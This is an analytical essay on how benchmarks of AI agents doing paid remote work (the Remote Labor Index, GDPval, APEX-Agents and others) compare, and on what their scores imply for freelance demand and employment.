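Eleven tasks at one small organisation can't support a general claim about office work. The test's strength is that the people who set the standard would have to use the result themselves, while RLI's evaluators can only imagine being in that position.

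### Partial credit is not a pass

Epoch AI's 65% is a share of requirements and RLI's 15.8% is a share of whole projects, so the difference between them does not show that Epoch AI's tasks were easier.

The share of criteria an AI meets can't be converted into the share of tasks it passes, because the pass rate also depends on how its mistakes are spread across tasks. On APEX-Agents in January, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have met all the criteria on a four-criterion task only 2.4% of the time (0.395⁴). It passed 24.0% of the tasks because it tended to get everything right or most things wrong. On the tasks it failed, it met only about a fifth of the criteria. In Epoch AI's test, the mistakes were spread across all the tasks, so there were no passes despite a much higher partial score.

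The next table lists models tested on RLI and on at least one of the tests with a pass or win rate. A dash means the sources above give no score.

| Model | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 39% | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1–2.5% | About even with experts | 23.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | – | – | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | – | – | 15.8% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | – | – | 22.0% |
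| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | – | 68.6% (leaderboard) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | – | – | 42.6% (v1.1) |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | – | 73.5% (leaderboard) | 43.4% (v1.1) |

Every model in the table had its lowest score on RLI. The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5 but did slightly worse on *Agents' Last Exam*, so a company could choose a different model depending on which leaderboard it used. Different scaffolds and time limits may explain part of the change in ranking.

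### How much work the tests cover

Even together, these tests leave out most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests with a government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each test question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matching questions. The matching followed a method from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which had found management and legal work badly underrepresented.

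By that count, the tests covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage also varies within fields. The tests include many of the tasks that lawyers do, but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do.

Mercor sells evaluations that could fill the gaps it reports, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to them. It calls the results provisional and admits that any tests missing from its list make coverage look too low. Its rules exclude tests that models have already mastered, and tests with fewer than 25 public tasks unless they are Mercor's own. RLI has only ten public projects, so it wouldn't qualify. The 90% also includes much physical work, which no test of computer skills could cover. The figure is therefore a poor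 guide to how much *remote* work remains untested, though the broad finding that tests cluster in a few fields is convincing.

Sun and colleagues did a similar exercise with their own list of 55 digital fields and found that GDPval covered 16, RLI 14, and *Agents' Last Exam* all 55. They built *Agents' Last Exam* around that list, so its full coverage is unsurprising. It can also cover a field without measuring much about how well AI performs in it, since version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, or about two per field, and only two are legal tasks.

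### Time horizons and why they don't fit RLI

Another way to compare models is by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The research organisation METR developed the measure with software tasks, including those in *HCAST* ("human-calibrated autonomy software tasks"; Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025).

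Researchers first record how long each task takes people. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of the two-hour tasks, two thirds of the one-hour tasks and a fifth of the eight-hour tasks.

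A horizon is only informative if the curve is reasonably steep. Suppose a better model has twice the odds of success on every task. If *b* is 1, the horizon doubles from two hours to four, but if *b* is 0.25, it grows 16-fold, to 32 hours. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) makes this point with data from thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, where the slope was shallower than METR's.

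When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by human working time in July 2026, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects whatever their length, it has no 50% horizon, and its 10% horizon is unlimited. If success rises with length, the calculation would identify the shortest projects a model can do instead of the longest. The Center for AI Safety therefore kept the automation rate as its main measure.

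The evidence could rule out a steep decline but probably not a gentle one. Working times are available for about 200 projects. If these were split into four equal groups, Fable 5 would average about eight successes per group, and the 95% interval for a group with eight would run from 8% to 29%. With a slope of 1, a success rate of 40% on three-hour projects would fall to about 4% on 45-hour ones, which would be easy to detect.

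Random errors in the freelancers' self-reported hours could also have hidden a decline, because they make any slope look flatter. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* checked for this problem and found that such errors were unlikely to explain its own shallow slope. The Center for AI Safety's announcement has no comparable check. But random errors alone wouldn't normally turn a falling success rate into a rising one.

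The mix of projects is a better explanation. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within some fields, such as coding. That can be true in every field and still disappear in the total, as these invented figures show:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Music transcription | 4 of 80 completed (5%) | 0 of 20 completed (0%) |
| Illustration | 8 of 20 completed (40%) | 16 of 80 completed (20%) |
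| Total | 12 of 100 (12%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The agent does better on long projects overall, but this may be because most of them are illustrations, and within each field it may do worse on long projects. In GDPval, win rates fell with length, which would fit this explanation if its tasks are more alike than RLI's in what makes them hard for a model. Testing the explanation for RLI would require comparing short and long projects within the same category, and 38 successes spread over 23 categories are too few for that.

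### Which test to use

The tests differ in who decides whether the work is good enough, and *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies them partly on that basis. It lists expert assessment for GDPval and RLI, a language model for APEX-Agents and fixed rules for *Agents' Last Exam*. The table matches each test with the question it is best suited to answer:

| Question | Test | Who or what decides | Best result above |
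|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent complete a creative or technical commission alone? | RLI | People comparing it with a freelancer's work | 41.3% of projects |
| Is a model's document or spreadsheet as good as an expert's? | GDPval | Experts who aren't told which version is human | About even with experts |
| Can an agent find the right answer in a professional firm's files? | APEX-Agents | An AI judge with a list of criteria | 75.5% of tasks |
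| Can an agent use specialist software to reach a result that can be checked? | Agents' Last Exam | Mostly scripts | 45.9% of tasks |
| Can an agent meet one employer's standard? | Epoch AI's staff-work test | The employer's own rubric | 65% of requirements, with no task up to standard |

The most useful test for an employer is the one whose deliverables and pass rule are closest to the work the agent would do. A studio that wants product animations should look at RLI, even if the same model does far better on APEX-Agents. A time horizon from software tasks is more useful than any score in the table for judging how long a coding job a model can manage. If no test resembles the work, an employer can, as Epoch AI did, give the agent about a dozen recent assignments and count how many of the results would have been acceptable from an employee.

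## What the score can and cannot say about jobs

When an agent completes an assignment, what happens to the person who used to do it depends partly on what the agent costs, how much more work clients order once the work gets cheaper, and how much people achieve with AI's help. Of these, the Remote Labor Index directly measures only the agent's running cost, so drawing conclusions about jobs from it requires additional assumptions.

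### How people read the result

WIRED took the 2.5% as evidence that AI was not about to replace office workers. Scale AI also saw no sign of imminent mass automation, and predicted that the immediate effect would be "augmentation", with AI helping people do parts of their work.

Hendrycks told Jones that people and AI working together would at first outperform either alone, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone".

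Mazeika and colleagues point out that when the electronic calculator took over the work of human calculators, those people could retrain for work the machine couldn't do. An AI able to do all current remote work would probably have many of the general mental skills that make such retraining possible, so it could also take over new jobs as they arose, leaving people with fewer jobs to move into.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because WIRED and Scale AI were describing the near future and the other two predictions have no date.

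### From completed projects to jobs

WIRED's conclusion holds only if employers won't cut staff until an agent can do whole assignments alone. But if five designers using AI can do the work of six, an employer can cut one job even if the automation rate is zero. The conclusion was sound for unaided agents in autumn 2025, and the parts of office jobs that the index leaves out would have made replacement even harder. But it became outdated quickly, since the best score reached 15.8% within nine months.

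Scale AI's prediction depends on agents helping people, but the Remote Labor Index provides no evidence that they do, because it did not measure whether a professional could have used the agents' failed work. An agent with a 97.5% failure rate could still be a very useful assistant, or it could be useless.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. OpenAI estimated for GDPval that an expert who tried GPT-5 first would finish 1.12 times as fast. Jones cites a less encouraging survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The survey's organisers put the cost at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000. That figure leaves out any time AI saved, so it can't show whether AI helped or hurt overall.

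Hendrycks's comparison with chess depends on agents reaching a point at which a person adds less value than they cost. Suppose an agent alone satisfies the client on 90% of $200 projects, and a person can raise that to 98% with 20 minutes of checking at $30 an hour. The check costs $10 and adds an average of $16 of accepted work per project, so it is worthwhile. If the agent alone reached 97% and checking still raised that to 98%, the check would add only $2. The numbers are invented, but they show how people could remain useful long after agents had become very good. The index compares only freelancers and agents working separately, so researchers would have to give the same projects to freelancers with AI to find out how close agents are to the point where human help is no longer worth its cost.

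The argument about new jobs applies only to an AI that can do all remote work, including kinds of task it did not train for. Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, is far from that. Even a score of 100% would not show that ability because, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, an AI with that score might still do worse than people at the work excluded from the index. The argument is a good reason not to be too reassured by how workers adapted to earlier machines, but it is about general intelligence, and the score adds little to it.

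All these views also leave open how much more work clients would order if it became cheaper. Suppose agents did a share *a* of all projects, old and new, and people took as long as before to do the rest. To keep the amount of human work constant, the number of projects would have to grow by *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 2.6% at Manus's score, 19% at Fable 5's and 70% at Fable 5.2's. Growth of 2.6% is easy to imagine, but growth of 70% would require a large response to lower prices, which the index does not measure.

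### Should a client try an agent first?

A client who is about to hire a freelancer could let an agent try first and hire the freelancer only if the agent fails. On average, each attempt gains or loses:

(chance of success × freelancer's price) − cost of the attempt − cost of checking the result

Manus completed projects worth $1,720 in 240 attempts, which saves the client an average of $7.17 per attempt. Generating the work cost $2.34 on average, which leaves $4.83 to pay for checking it. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes, so trying Manus saves money only if the checker costs less than about $25 an hour. A client whose time is worth $40 an hour would lose almost $3 per attempt.

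The other agents of 2025 were a worse bet:

| Agent | Saved per attempt | Left after the $2.34 | Checker's hourly cost at which trying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | $7.17 | $4.83 | $25.40 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | $5.33 | $2.99 | $15.80 |
| GPT-5 (in OpenHands) | $4.92 | $2.58 | $13.60 |
| Grok 4 | $3.58 | $1.24 | $6.50 |
| ChatGPT agent | $2.17 | −$0.17 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.88 | −$1.47 | None |

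On these figures, the last two agents would lose money even if checking were free. But $2.34 is the average cost across all the agents, so an agent that cost less to run would do better than the table shows.

The results for Manus are also uncertain because they depend on six successes. If its true success rate was between 1.2% and 5.3%, and its successes had the same average price, the break-even cost of a checker could be anywhere from about $6 to $68 an hour.

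A real client also has only the brief and their own idea of what they want, without the freelancer's version that the evaluators could use for comparison. Some clients would judge the work faster because they know exactly what they need, but someone who has never commissioned a 3D model may not know which faults to look for. If checking took half an hour, trying Manus would save money only if the checker's time cost less than $10 an hour.

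The calculation also assumes that the client never accepts bad work. A client checking alone will make more mistakes than the study's evaluators did as a group, and some of those mistakes are expensive. If a jeweller discovers after casting that a ring's prongs won't hold the stone, the loss could exceed the freelancer's fee.

The score also leaves out some benefits of using an agent. A failed attempt may contain a usable sketch or sound clip, and a successful one saves the client from advertising the job and reading proposals. But the score also leaves out the delay to the project when a client waits for an agent that fails.

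Most importantly, an agent's chance of success depends on the project. With a checker at $25 an hour, an attempt costs $7.09 in total, so the agent needs a 3.5% chance of success on a $200 project for the client to break even. Manus's chance was probably much higher than that for a simple advertisement and much lower for an apartment redesign. A client who tried agents only on jobs like those agents had already done successfully could therefore save money even with an expensive checker.

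It is unclear whether the rise in scores has made trying an agent a better deal, because attempts have also become more expensive. If the projects Fable 5 completed had an average price of $200, it saved about $32 per attempt. If their average price was $632.60, the mean for the whole set, it saved about $100. Either amount would cover an attempt that cost $20 but not one that used the full $150 allowance. The actual cost per attempt and the average price of the completed projects are not public.

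### What happened to freelance work

Clients changed what they bought before agents could finish whole projects. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured each field's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time by at least half without lowering quality. They then compared how the number of contracts changed in more and less exposed fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all fields equally, such as a general slowdown.

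After the release, contracts in the most exposed field, translation, fell by about 7.0% relative to a field with no exposure. In the last year of the data, the gap was 9.6%. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes the 7% as the fall in overall demand in exposed fields, but it is the difference between the two ends of the scale. Because the model assumes a straight line between them, it implies smaller falls for most work:

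| Field | Exposure score | Implied fall relative to an unexposed field |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 | 7.0% |
| Content writing | 0.62 | 5.4% |
| Web development | 0.31 | 2.8% |
| Average freelancer in the sample | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 3D modelling | 0.18 | 1.6% |
| Video and animation | 0.14 | 1.3% |
| Graphic design, audio production | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because freelancers had no contracts in more than half of the quarters. To include those quarters, Siddiq and Zhang added one to every count before taking logarithms, so the 7.0% is strictly a fall in the number of contracts plus one.

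The sample also includes only people who had work in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. If a client switched to a newcomer, the study counts the established freelancer's loss but not the newcomer's gain. Knowledge at Wharton reports that total earnings and contracts on one platform held steady after ChatGPT's release, while established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids and those in the most threatened fields often moved into new kinds of work. A fall in one group's contracts can therefore overstate the fall in the whole market.

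The exposure scores create an error in the other direction. They measure what a language model can do with text, so graphic design and audio production score zero, although several of the agents' successes on the index involved logos, advertisements and sound. Image generators may have taken work from the designers whom the study treats as unaffected. In *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a 17% fall in job posts for image creation after image generators appeared. If designers in the comparison group lost work this way, the true effect on translators and writers was larger than 7.0%.

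Demirci, Hannane and Zhu also found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to manual-intensive ones within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises an earlier study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that contracts in exposed occupations fell only 2% and earnings 5%. The studies compare different fields and count different things. Many job posts never lead to a hire, so posts and contracts need not fall together. There is strong evidence of a decline, but its size remains uncertain.

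In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. For each of 63 categories of work, they divided the category's share of ChatGPT conversations by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, then checked whether its share of posts had risen or fallen by late 2025. The results for 43 categories were consistent with simple substitution, in that work relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work relatively rare in ChatGPT gained share.

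Content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, while the share of posts for video and animation grew by about a third. The larger share matches the agents' weakness at video on the index. Because the total number of posts was shrinking, the number of video and animation posts grew by less than a third, if it grew at all.

Another 14 categories were relatively rare in ChatGPT but lost share, and six were common there but gained share. Web development makes up less than half a per cent of the sampled conversations, yet its share of Upwork posts fell by two percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. One possible reason is that the sample comes from consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it would miss people who build websites with separate coding agents. Chin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they present their results as descriptive, not as proof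 of cause and effect.

They also found growing variety in posts that involve AI. Those posts had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but the posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, so clients were evidently ordering bigger projects. The comparison is between different jobs at the same time, so it doesn't show that AI made any particular project bigger. All six people behind the report work for OpenAI or Upwork, and both companies benefit from the message that freelancers still have a role alongside AI.

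Upwork's financial results are less encouraging. In the second quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported 4% fewer active clients than a year before and 4% less spending through the site, at $966 million, although spending per client rose by 5%. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that simpler work "continues to shift toward automation". In the third quarter, Upwork reported $914 million in spending. The rival site Fiverr fell more sharply, with 22% fewer active buyers and 10% less revenue, according to The Next Web's *Upwork cuts full-year forecast as AI pressures its marketplace*.

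These totals reflect several causes. In a call transcribed by Intrinsic Alpha (2026), Brown blamed AI for a decline in contracts of $500 or less, and war and political instability for a slowdown in larger ones. Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* quotes Brown calling AI's overall effect "marginally a net headwind". As chief executive, Brown had reasons to prefer some explanations for disappointing sales over others, but could also see which contracts were disappearing.

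### How demand can fall when agents seldom finish a project

One explanation is that clients now do small jobs themselves. Someone who once paid a freelancer $100 for a blog post can ask ChatGPT for a draft, correct two paragraphs and publish it. The freelancer loses the project even though no agent has completed it alone. The client may also accept a worse post than a freelancer would write because it is nearly free and arrives at once, even though the same post would count as a failure on the index.

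The evidence for this explanation is strongest for content writing, which accounts for 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3% of recent Upwork posts. Brown's remark about contracts of $500 or less is also consistent with it. If prices on the index follow the log-normal curve described earlier, nearly three quarters of its projects cost $500 or less. But the idea that clients are switching in this way is still a well-supported guess, because the evidence consists of totals. The conversations and job posts in Chin and colleagues' study come from separate samples, so nobody has followed a client who stopped hiring and started using ChatGPT for the same work.

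Another explanation is that freelancers work faster with AI. If every project took 30% less time, 100 projects of ten hours each would require 700 hours of work instead of 1,000, and clients would have to order 43% more projects to bring the total back to 1,000. This is conjecture as far as these studies go, because none of them measured how long the same project took before and after. Faster work also can't by itself explain why the number of contracts fell, since a faster freelancer still needs a contract for each project.

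Faster or better work with AI could, however, change who gets hired. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's self-description, credentials and reputation predicted the number of contracts they won. In the fields most exposed to AI, the combined importance of these signals fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed fields, and the importance of price rose by 1.1%. The advantage of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones shrank by 6.2%, and by 10.3% in the last year. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang interpret these changes to mean that clients increasingly see freelancers as interchangeable, because AI narrows the gap in quality between them.

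This interpretation is plausible but less certain than the fall in contracts. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly reshuffled the exposure scores among fields, about one reshuffle in six produced a last-year change in the advantage of strong profiles as large as the observed one, and one in eight produced as large a move towards cheaper freelancers. Only 0.5% of reshuffles produced both. The data also don't show why clients chose particular freelancers or whether freelancers were using AI.

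The Remote Labor Index excluded writing categories, which explains much of the apparent conflict between low scores and falling demand without any guess about clients' behaviour. Writing is among the fields with the highest exposure to AI and the clearest decline in demand. The index contains very little of it, so low scores on work such as 3D models and video are not evidence that copywriters' work was safe.

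Freelancing is also an uncertain guide to overall employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that online platforms cover a small part of the labour market and largely leave out what happens inside teams and firms. A client can stop hiring freelancers by not posting the next job. An employer whose designer has less to do could dismiss them, but could also give them other work or not replace them when they retire. Demand for freelancers may therefore respond to AI sooner and more sharply than employment does, though a study of freelancers alone can't confirm that.
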